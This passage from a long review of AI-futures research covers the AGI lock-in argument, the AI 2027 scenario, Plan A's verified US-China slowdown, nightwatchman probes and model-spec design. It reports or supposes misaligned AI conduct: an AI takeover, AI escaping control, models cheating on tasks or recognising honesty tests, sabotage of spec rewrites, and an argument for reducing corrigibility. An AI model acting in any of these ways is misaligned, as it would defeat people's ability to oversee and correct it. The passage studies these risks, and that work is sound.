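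He then explains how AI could make early choices last, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose a world government wants to keep its constitution forever. It could take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. Make every military and police system obey that AGI.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
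4. Reload an original copy from time to time to check that the working versions have not drifted from their purpose.

In the past, rulers died, chose disloyal heirs or lost control of their subjects. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. A regime that could also design its citizens would not need to watch them, because it could create people who sincerely approved of it.

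A government would not need all this technology at the start. If it could secure its power for 10 years, it might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He and Moorhouse had already argued that the first division of other star systems could be just as lasting.

MacAskill estimates that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as expected variance, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from events other than extinction or AI takeover.

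His mechanisms make lasting control plausible, but they do not show that people today can predict which early choices will turn out well. The constitution would last only as long as the AGI stayed aligned with it, and even a perfect copy of that AGI might have no sensible answer to questions its designers never imagined. The case is strongest for preventing outcomes that look bad on nearly every view, such as rule by an immortal tyrant.

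### Viatopia and how it differs from survival

The series adds some detail to the founders' idea of viatopia, a state of the world that is very likely to lead to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, people with many moral views could flourish, many futures would still be possible, and societies would make major decisions thoughtfully.

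Someone who cared only about survival could accept a peaceful world government that fixed its laws forever, but someone aiming for viatopia would oppose it because later generations could not correct its mistakes. The two aims also differ on disasters that kill billions but leave enough survivors to rebuild. On Bostrom's argument, these matter much less than extinction, but MacAskill fears that they could destroy today's democracies and leave a less trusting and less open-minded culture.

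Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes ways to get closer to viatopia. Several would postpone decisions that people are not yet wise enough to make. For example, new laws on digital minds or space could expire unless legislators renewed them, as Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to do after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, likewise began with interim agreements. Its members started to negotiate permanent ones five years later, and the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

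Other proposals would improve the decisions themselves:

- Countries could replace voting systems in which each voter names a single candidate, since researchers have long known of better ones.
- Donors could pay for AI systems to do macrostrategy research as soon as they are good enough at it.
- Developers could give AI good values as well as making it obedient, so that it gives better advice and does less harm if it ever takes control.

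MacAskill warns that he has not examined these ideas deeply and expects many of them to be misguided or even harmful. Forethought has continued this line of work, and its *William MacAskill* page lists the January 2026 essays *Viatopia* and *Beyond Existential Risk*, the latter written with Guive Assadi.

### A guard on every spacecraft

People cannot keep every option open forever, because some options are dangerous. In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor of Forethought examine an extreme case they call "galactic anarchy", in which people let every settlement around every star govern itself as it likes.

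News can take millions of years to travel from one galaxy to another, so no central government could punish a crime in time. Neighbours could not intervene either if stars are easy to defend. A single settlement could waste enormous resources in a race to claim more, or create suffering on an astronomical scale. It might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light.

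Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible, but even very rare disasters become likely when there are enough settlements. If 100 billion settlements each had a one-in-a-billion chance of going badly wrong, about 100 of them would.

Delaney and Taylor therefore propose that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over its settlement and enforce a short universal code against seizing others' property, causing astronomical suffering or destroying the universe. It would stop any new probe that did not carry a copy of the nightwatchman. The settlers would govern themselves in everything else.

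The nightwatchman could also enforce the kind of bargains that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for. For example, someone on Earth might agree to create blissful beings in return for a favour in the Andromeda galaxy. If the partner there cheats, the person on Earth may not find out for two million years, but a nightwatchman in Andromeda could make the partner comply from the start.

The idea came from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. An AI alignment researcher who spent a week at Forethought proposed something similar in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. The researcher later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been considering nearly the same idea in 2022.

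A network of nightwatchmen would be a permanent commitment of the kind that viatopia is meant to postpone. The code could stop moral progress if it were too broad or too hard to change, and dangerous groups could evade or rewrite it if it were too narrow or too easy to change. Delaney and Taylor would let legitimate authorities send updates, for example after a universal vote. But anyone who gained control of the updates could then control every settlement, and an urgent warning might still take millions of years to arrive.

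Identical nightwatchmen would also share any hidden flaw. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design leaves a 1% chance that every settlement has a flawed nightwatchman. With ten independent designs, the chance that all are flawed is almost zero, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6%. Variety therefore protects people from their nightwatchmen, but makes it more likely that someone gets past one and destroys the universe.

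The guards would probably have to monitor every large industrial site. Delaney and Taylor suggest that the guards could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of one another's reach. That would limit the period of surveillance, but it would leave nobody to prevent astronomical suffering afterwards. Delaney and Taylor would probably oppose the plan if engineers could not guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

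Until the first probes leave, waiting keeps options open and prevents these disasters, and by Bostrom's calculations even a delay of a few centuries would lose very little. Once they leave, people would have to give up some freedom or accept some risk of catastrophe. The description of viatopia is little help with that choice, because it includes both low risk and open options without ranking them.

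### Objections to aiming for a very good future

MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection, and it is why he does not rank flourishing above survival. He replies that people already have plausible things to try and should find out how well they work. The proposals show that there is work people could do, but nobody has shown that any of them would raise *F* by even a hundredth of a percentage point. The best candidates are measures that also help with survival, such as preventing coups and improving the advice that governments get from AI. People can support these without deciding which aim matters more.

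Another problem is that people who disagree about what is good will also disagree about *F*. MacAskill replies that the argument does not require objective moral truths, because someone who rejects them can measure the future by what they would want after careful reflection. One person can then use the model, but a society may have no single *F* to improve. In the EA Forum discussion, Moorhouse accepted that people can coherently hold what he called "humanity forever" views, which are less open to changes in values, although he thinks they are harder to defend than they first appear.

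Viatopia reduces this disagreement but does not remove it. People who think that one religion is true, or that tradition should guide society, may see little value in encouraging many moral views and constant reflection. They could fairly object that the supposedly neutral starting point already favours liberals.

Acting on contested values could also be dangerous. Someone who believes that only a narrow range of futures is good, and that other people will not converge on it, might decide to seize as much power as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond by imagining a person who has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. If values never converge, this would bring the future only about a millionth of the way to that person's ideal. If values do tend to converge, the same person could probably achieve more by reducing risks or improving institutions.

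This is a good answer for nearly everyone, but not for the people whose choices matter most. The head of a leading AI company or a powerful state might hope to gain far more than a ten-millionth of the world's power. These leaders need other reasons for restraint, including the possibility that their own values are wrong, and everyone else needs safeguards that work even if the leaders are not persuaded.

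Some people think preventing extinction should still come first. One reason is that the chance of catastrophe may be much higher than MacAskill believes. If *S* were 0.2 and *F* 0.1, a percentage point of flourishing would be worth only two points of survival instead of eight, so survival would come first if it were more than twice as easy to improve. Another reason is that survivors can still correct their mistakes. MacAskill replies that they may lose that chance if a government or an early division of space locks in a bad outcome.

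MacAskill concedes more to those who give special weight to people alive today, since obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people, while a future much less good than it could have been might harm none of them. Someone who cares mainly about the present generation can therefore put survival first and still accept all of his arguments about the long term.

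## From forecasts to plans for slowing or sharing the transition, 2025 to 2026

Safeguards against coups, better institutions and alignment research all take time, and an intelligence explosion could leave people very little. The AI Futures Project began by forecasting how much time remains. By 2026 it was also asking how governments could gain more time. Forethought's researchers had taken up that question too.

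Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project, became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post that predicted the next few years of AI surprisingly well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year later, which limited what he could say in public. He left in a dramatic split in mid-2024 and founded the project to write a sequel to the post.

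### How AI 2027 works

The sequel, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and describes the years to the end of 2027 in short, dated chapters. According to the authors' summary, which a reader named Manuel reposted on the EA Forum, they projected trends such as the growth of computing power and asked how companies and governments would respond. They also drew on comments from experts and on war games, in which people play those companies and governments and react to one another's moves. The team worked on the story and its supporting calculations in parallel, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

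Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team chose what they thought most likely for the important points, such as timing, misalignment and the government's role. They then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals of a misaligned AI. A story with ten independent details, each 70% likely, would come true in full only about 3% of the time, so a few wrong details are weak evidence about whether the main argument is right.

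In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. China steals one of them, Agent-2, and the two countries start to treat AI as an arms race. By mid-2027 Agent-2 and its successor have automated most of OpenBrain's research, and progress is ten times as fast as before. The company then builds Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and finds evidence that it is misaligned.

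The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 because China is close behind, and Agent-4's successors eventually take over and kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and replaces Agent-4 with systems its staff can understand, but a small committee ends up in control of superintelligence. Both endings depend on the tenfold speed-up, because it leaves people only months to notice a problem and agree on a response.

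### The dispute over the timelines model

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the model behind the scenario's dates. The model partly relied on extending METR's time horizons until they were long enough for AI to count as a superhuman coder. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, by the same arithmetic as Ord's shrinking generation times. This happens whether AI starts with tasks that take an hour or a second. titotal objected that there was little evidence for such a curve and that it made the abilities of current AI almost irrelevant to the forecast.

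Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that titotal had found some mistakes, promised to fix most of them and paid a $500 reward. They denied that the criticism overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

titotal was right that the model could not support precise dates. But its authors had not relied on it completely. It gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain errors that nobody had found. METR's doubling times have also shortened since then, as the disputed curve implied, although this doesn't show that they will keep shrinking by a tenth each time.

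### How the forecasts have held up

The AI Futures Project included enough numbers in its AI 2027 scenario to check the predictions later. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
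| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so the authors averaged the categories to keep those seven from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as on a graph the project originally shared, which contained an error.

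The authors chose the less flattering average and published their calculations, although grading their own work left them some room to be generous. The result can also be used to adjust the dates. *AI 2027* has AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors gave a later range, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing and staff to slow.

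The AI Futures Project's forecasts got later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In January 2026, several newspapers exaggerated the shift to later dates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* pointed out that the newspapers had compared the project's old most likely year, 2027, with its new median dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had already been 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared.

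The group now mostly forecasts the "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo (2026) gave faster growth in time horizons as one reason. He also said Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

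In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's and again moved its forecasts slightly earlier. It also added two forecasting methods that do not use time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was twofold, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. The starting point is hard to measure. METR's study of programmers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in a survey. Starting from 1.2 moves the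 date to spring 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledged they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Plan A, a deal between the United States and China

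Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have explicitly assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. In the scenario it published on 9 July 2026, governments decide that AI should develop more slowly. The *AI 2040* announcement calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". Under Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The six authors, led by Thomas Larsen, wrote their policy proposal as a story to test it. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports their view that most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. The story assumes an unusually wise American government, but they tried to make every other country behave realistically.

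Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the US president proposes to China in 2029 that both countries stop racing to build AI. It argues that China could accept, because its leaders also fear losing control of AI and are behind, so an enforced tie would suit them. Neither government would have to trust the other, because each could check what the other does with its chips.

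Checking is possible because advanced AI needs vast numbers of specialised chips. Only a few factories make them, and most are in data centres too large to hide. The first year of the deal goes as follows:

1. Large owners of chips and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and analysts compare the lists.
2. Each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres and chip factories.
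3. Companies stop all new training. They can keep running existing models, with devices on the hardware to show that nobody is secretly training a new one.
4. Investigators look for missing chips with satellite images, and governments offer money and an amnesty to owners who come forward.

By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. Hamamoto's figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips, so 1% of the total would still be a large stock of 2.8 million. But the total reaches 60 billion by 2034 in the scenario. A hidden stock that never grew would then be about 0.005% of the total, which is why the authors expect secret projects to fall far behind the open ones.

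Research restarts in 2030 under rules that most of the world has joined. Companies must publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private. This lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and it lets outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. Each country regulates its own companies, which avoids creating a world regulator that someone could capture.

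Another danger is that if the deal collapsed, the growing stock of chips would make a new race much faster than the old one. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that there might by then be ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. To make progress reversible, the plan would have China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. A country that broke the deal would then lose most of the chips it needed to benefit from breaking it.

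In the scenario, AI matches top human experts in every field in 2035, and governments pause any further increase in its abilities. Companies keep these systems in secure data centres, where AIs from different developers monitor one another, and put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. The pause can continue indefinitely if this work fails, but it succeeds, and in 2040 people begin handing power to AI and resume the move to superintelligence.

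The authors expect any deal to break down eventually, so they did not choose a longer delay. Scott Alexander notes that the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the one with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid 1.5% of the world's chips might also reach superintelligence on its own after somewhat more than a decade, and better algorithms would slowly reduce the need for large data centres.

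### A slowdown with explosive growth

Life would change faster under Plan A than at any time in history. In the version Hamamoto read, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032. At that rate it would double in under two years, compared with 23 years at the usual American rate of about 3%. AI and robots do about 20% of all work by value in 2032 and 85% in 2035.

Few people would have paid jobs. In the July interview, 8% of Americans are in work in 2036–37, while in the version Hamamoto read in October, 17% are in 2038. Companies pay for permits to use computing power and robots, and most of the money goes to American adults as a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $45,000 each in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The authors call this unequal split a concession to political reality and do not consider it fair.

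Lifland compared Plan A with the main alternatives, assuming that governments or companies attempt each one from early 2029. The last column of the table gives the range of five authors' estimates.

| Plan | Time from automated coder to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
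| B: sabotage China's programme and use the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in his exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. He estimates that moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of a great future by about three points, which is a large benefit if a policy campaign could achieve it. He thinks AI has more than a one-in-four chance of taking over even under Plan A.

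### Objections to Plan A

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute objected on economic grounds. Hamamoto reports that he considered 50% growth in a year close to "science fantasy", since even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. The authors say they are unsure of the numbers but confident that AI will transform the economy. Much slower growth would undermine the dividend but not verification, which depends on chips being scarce and traceable.

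*What Plan A Cannot Verify* accepts that the plan makes cheating visible and costly, but argues that verification still depends on people to interpret the evidence inspectors produce. An official under pressure to preserve the deal might have to decide whether a missing shipment is an accounting error or part of a secret project. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the authors write that they disagreed with each other about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

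The plan's openness worries some people who are more pessimistic about AI. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that publishing research would then give the method to everyone. The commenter wanted governments to treat such ideas like nuclear secrets. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to the idea if there was enough political support. Another participant noted that if only the American and Chinese governments had the method, each could use it without the other knowing.

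Secrecy would therefore gain time but leave the deal unstable. The plan is to slow progress in algorithms and get more of the gains from chips, because governments can switch off data centres but can't withdraw an algorithm once people know it. A commenter proposed nearly the reverse, severely restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. Either approach would fail if someone found a few very efficient algorithms.

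Some readers want an indefinite halt, which the authors call Plan S. The authors are sympathetic and think Plan S might be better than Plan A. They recommend Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so, and alignment researchers would have spent those years without more advanced systems to study. The choice depends mostly on how long a treaty would last and how hard alignment is. Plan A aims to finish by 2040, so someone who expects alignment to take 50 years has little reason to prefer it.

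The politics may be the hardest part. A reader in the EA Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspected that the scenario was too strange to persuade politicians. The story also moves from "Beginning to Trust AIs" in 2039 to handing over power in 2040, which gives voters hardly any time to understand the change, let alone consent to it. The format makes it hard to tell whether the authors want that speed or merely think nothing slower is feasible. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience would probably not listen.

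The AI policy commentator Séb Krier objected that a detailed story can make a plan seem more coherent than it is, and that greater state power is dangerous in itself. The authors replied that they wanted to spread power and were not proposing to nationalise AI companies. They added that the US government already has strong powers over them and that transparency would let the public see how it used those powers. They later softened their reply and withdrew two of its claims.

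They also changed the order of the steps they proposed. In August they suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Kokotajlo said that the leading companies spend about half their computing power on AI research, and recommended cutting that share to about 10%. Companies could use the rest to serve customers and study safety. Regulating US companies first is much easier to start than a treaty, but it gives up Plan A's main attraction, which is that neither country has to slow down before it can check on the other.

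### Intelsat and a shared AGI project

Plan A keeps many companies in business and has governments watch them. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought considered a different arrangement, in which several countries would build AGI together. People who propose this often have in mind CERN, the European physics laboratory. Intelsat's satellite network is a closer comparison, because CERN does not make a highly valuable product that could shift the balance of power.

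The United States led Intelsat because it had the best technology, and other countries joined to get a share of the network and a say in running it. Members held shares and votes in proportion to what they invested. In 1964 the American share was 61%, held by Comsat, a private company created by Congress. Western European countries together had about 30%.

Important decisions needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others. At first that meant 73.5% of the votes, so the United States could block these decisions but could not pass them alone. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, a member's share depended on its use of the network. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, and a separate assembly gave each country one vote.

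An AGI project like Intelsat could give the United States enough control to make joining worthwhile, while a president who wanted to misuse the system would still need the support of some foreign partners. Starting on interim terms, as Intelsat did, would also help bring countries in.

The comparison is weakest on enforcement. A country that broke Intelsat's rules could not use its satellites to overpower the other members, whereas whoever physically controlled an AGI project might ignore the vote. Partners would need leverage over the project, such as control of essential chips or of part of the computing power. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network. If China did the same with AGI, the race would continue between two larger teams. A single project would also concentrate power, which had made a member of Forethought's team unsure about the idea at the launch.

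### A global convention

Forethought's January 2026 proposal for a "global convention" leaves more of these choices open. Governments would agree in advance on signs that an intelligence explosion had begun. When those signs appeared, the United States would briefly pause its most advanced AI development and call countries together to negotiate treaties on the decisions ahead. The same negotiation could cover digital minds, new weapons and space, so a country could concede on one issue in return for something on another.

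Politicians may find it easier to promise a meeting later than to accept a slowdown now. But the promise is useful only if people can recognise when the meeting is due. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, ranged from less than a doubling to more than one. If a doubling had been the agreed sign that the explosion had started, governments could have disagreed about whether it had. An independent panel could settle such disputes if companies gave it the evidence they now keep private.

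A short pause would also leave little time for treaties. Intelsat's members took about two years to negotiate their permanent agreements, even though they were only dividing up a telephone and television network. A convention would be much more likely to succeed if governments arrived with drafts and working inspection methods.

### Whether the United States could slow down first

Companies sometimes pause work without a treaty. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access.

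Countries are usually more reluctant, because they fear a rival will overtake them. Avi Parrack of Forethought argues that the United States has room to slow down, since it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. The ratio may be somewhat lower. The AI Futures Project considers 12% of the world's total a reasonable estimate of China's share, and even if the United States had all the rest, it would have only about seven times as much as China.

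Kokotajlo's proposal to the Senate shows how a ninefold lead in computing would let American companies slow down and stay ahead. If they cut the share of computing they use for AI research from a half to a tenth, while Chinese companies kept using half, the Americans would still have 1.8 times as much for research. Slower American progress would also slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies learn from American models and methods.

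If the United States stopped adding chips and China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse used for the world, China would catch up in about two years and five months. The US lead in models is shorter, at about seven months by the measure the AI Futures Project used in August. The United States could therefore keep its lead through a slowdown lasting months, or a modest one lasting longer, without China's agreement, but not through the ten years that Plan A sets aside for alignment.

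## Designing how AI systems behave and advise, 2025 to 2026

A developer can change how its own AI behaves without the agreement between several governments that a treaty needs, and a small team can build a better forecasting tool without anyone's permission. Forethought's researchers began this kind of work at the launch in March 2025. By 2026 they were proposing specific traits for AI systems.

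### Tools for judgment, coordination and particular risks

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that some AI applications could help people survive the dangers AI creates, and that people should speed up work on these applications instead of waiting for the market to supply them. They described three kinds of tools: some for seeing problems coming, some for agreeing on a response, and some for carrying it out.

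Tools for judgment include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps people reason about moral questions. Tools for coordination include automated negotiators, which could explore far more possible deals than diplomats have time for, and AI arms inspectors that could check a secret site without leaking what they saw. The third kind of tool deals with specific dangers, and includes automated safety research, stronger computer security, and screening systems that stop someone from ordering the ingredients of a new virus.

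Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested four ways to make an AI tool available sooner. For a negotiation tool, researchers could collect examples of good agreements and build a test that scores the tool's proposals, giving developers something to train against. Engineers could write software around an existing model to get better results from it. Supporters could persuade an AI company to reserve computing power for improving the tool. Others could remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, for example by building the privacy protections diplomats would need before they used it.

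They expected these efforts to bring commercially attractive tools forward by only weeks or months, and neglected ones by perhaps years. Even a few months could matter when AI is improving quickly. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, a tool built on a six-month-old model can handle tasks only about a third as long as those the newest model can handle. A short gain could also change which of two abilities arrives first. If AI that can design a dangerous virus is due in June and the screening system that would catch the virus is due in August, a three-month gain would have the screening ready in May.

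This is a good argument for building tools that few customers will pay for, such as treaty verification, but a weaker one for general research assistants, which companies already have good reason to build. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools immediately, and that the share could later exceed half. Those numbers are judgments, since nobody has measured how much sooner any tool arrived because of such work.

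The tools can also do harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warned that some could help a clique keep power, and that software for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents. A government could use such software to prove that it will carry out threats as well as keep promises, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's hopes for compromise depend on preventing threats.

### Which alignment work AI could take over

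Automated safety research might be the most valuable of these tools, and Cotton-Barratt later looked at it more closely. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, a November 2026 article for Forethought, he divides the work as follows:

- Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have decided what to measure.
- Conceptual research means working out what alignment is, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
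- Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

Anthropic's experiment with a team of Claude agents was empirical research, since people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to take over this kind of work without special encouragement, because the work requires almost the same skills as making AI more capable. Conceptual research is harder to automate because nobody can quickly check whether a new idea about the goal is an improvement. METR's experience fits this, since models designed evaluations for its staff, who found none of them useful.

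There could therefore be a period when AI can run thousands of alignment experiments but cannot choose a good measure of success. A laboratory that rewards models for passing an honesty test might end up with models that recognise the test. Cotton-Barratt thinks optimising for the best available measure could even produce worse results than using a training method that researchers have good reasons to trust. He concludes that people should work on better measures now.

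Cotton-Barratt calls automating conceptual research to a very high standard "winning", because such a system could plan the rest of the work. Empirical and direct work are ways of "not losing" until then. How to divide effort between them depends on when AI first becomes able to escape control. If that happens early, safety measures for current systems come first. If AI can escape only once it can plan well where answers can't be checked, the most dangerous and most helpful systems will need similar abilities, and even a modest head start could decide which arrive first. He thinks the later date is more likely but is uncertain enough to want some investment in every approach.

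Under his preferred route, people would rely on AI for the conclusions they are least able to check, and those conclusions would come from systems about as capable as the ones that could plot against people. A lot would then depend on what developers have trained these systems to value.

### What belongs in a model spec

Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?*, by James Tillman, offers a checklist of reasons for including a trait in a model spec. Tillman thinks people support specs for different purposes and therefore picture different documents. OpenAI, for example, presents its spec as a public framework in *Our approach to the Model Spec* and hopes it will help make the arrival of AGI "democratically legible". An engineer may mostly want a text that works well for training the model.

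| Reason to include a trait | A trait that does well | How it can clash with another reason |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the AI more useful or less harmful | A firm rule against helping to build weapons of mass destruction | A strong drive to do good could bias an AI that works as a judge or journalist |
| Outsiders can check it | A clear order of whose instructions come first | Courage may be valuable, but evaluators will disagree about what it requires |
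| Society can agree on it and defend it | Impartiality towards the developer and the government | A value that only some worldviews support might improve behaviour but would impose on everyone else |
| Developers can train it without bad side effects | Honesty, which goes with a generally good character | A rigid rule is easy to check but may teach the model something bad about itself |

The last clash comes from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. If developers teach a model to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this would not help the user, the model may learn that it is the kind of system that protects itself at the user's expense. It may then behave that way in other situations.

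Some rules are worth publishing even if the model would follow them anyway. An AI probably won't have secret loyalties unless somebody trains them into it, but if the company has promised in writing that there are none, an employee who discovers such training can cite the promise when reporting it. Other statements look reassuring but achieve little. A model that "cares about decentralisation" can do almost nothing about who gets access to AI, because the company decides that through its contracts. Tillman warns that such a line could become a "fake guardrail".

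Tillman does not rank the four reasons, so readers can use the checklist to identify what a dispute is about, but not to settle it. For instance, the wording that trains a model best may differ from the wording that outsiders can most easily check, and he suggests a spec might need separate sections for the two.

### Why today's choices may last

Developers describe their specs as temporary. OpenAI intends its spec to apply up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to change Claude's constitution in important ways. In *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, Tillman gives four reasons to think present AI behaviour could persist anyway.

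Companies train new models partly on the written reasoning of older ones, and this can pass on habits even after the data is filtered. In one experiment, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, then kept only the attempts in which it had not cheated. A second model trained on those attempts still picked up the tendency to cheat, probably because the reasoning had discussed cheating.

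Companies are also slow to change a spec, because many teams have to agree on a new one and billions of conversations have already exposed the faults of the old one. During an intelligence explosion, with a much better model arriving every week, exhausted managers would probably keep the existing spec as the safe choice. They might also not want AI to rewrite it, since a misaligned system could use the opportunity to sabotage them.

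Customers are a third source of inertia. Many users objected when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, and other companies build software that assumes a model will refuse harmful requests. The fourth is public expectation, which Tillman thinks mostly protects good behaviour. If everyone knows that AI models are impartial, people will see a government's demand for a loyal one as a power grab.

The evidence is strongest for training data, but even there Tillman expects that developers could reverse narrow, noticeable habits by training against them. Broad attitudes would be harder to change. The argument about an intelligence explosion is plausible but speculative, because no company has had to revise a spec under that kind of pressure.

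Tillman wants developers to prepare for changes they may need to make quickly. They could write an alternative spec, build the training data for it and try it on small internal models. One change he suggests preparing for is reducing corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct or retrain it. He suspects that the best futures may need AI that pursues the good independently, and he acknowledges that many people disagree. Preparing for this change is risky because a company with a less corrigible model ready might release it too early, and could then find the decision hard to undo.

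He also recommends looking out for "wet cement" moments, when nobody has yet settled how AI should behave in a new role. AI agents are beginning to deal with people other than their users, and there is no firm custom about whether an agent may mislead the other side in a negotiation. Developers will soon also have to decide what an AI should infer about a user from seeing their room through a camera.

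### An order that may be illegal

Tom Davidson's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, an October 2026 paper for Forethought, describes situations where an AI cannot do everything people want of it. In one, General Rennick commands a corps of autonomous vehicles and drones through an AI system. He tells the AI that foreign agents have compromised the civilian government and orders it to send the corps to secure the Capitol.

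Rennick supports the order with an authentic memorandum from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch. The memorandum concludes that the deployment would be lawful under the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops inside the country. The AI thinks the legal reasoning is unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. It does not know that the office's new head is an associate of Rennick's.

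People want military AI to refuse illegal orders and also to accept the rulings of legitimate human authorities. If the AI defers to the memorandum, Rennick needs only one corrupt lawyer instead of thousands of willing soldiers. If it refuses, it puts its own reading of the law above that of the officials whose job is to interpret it.

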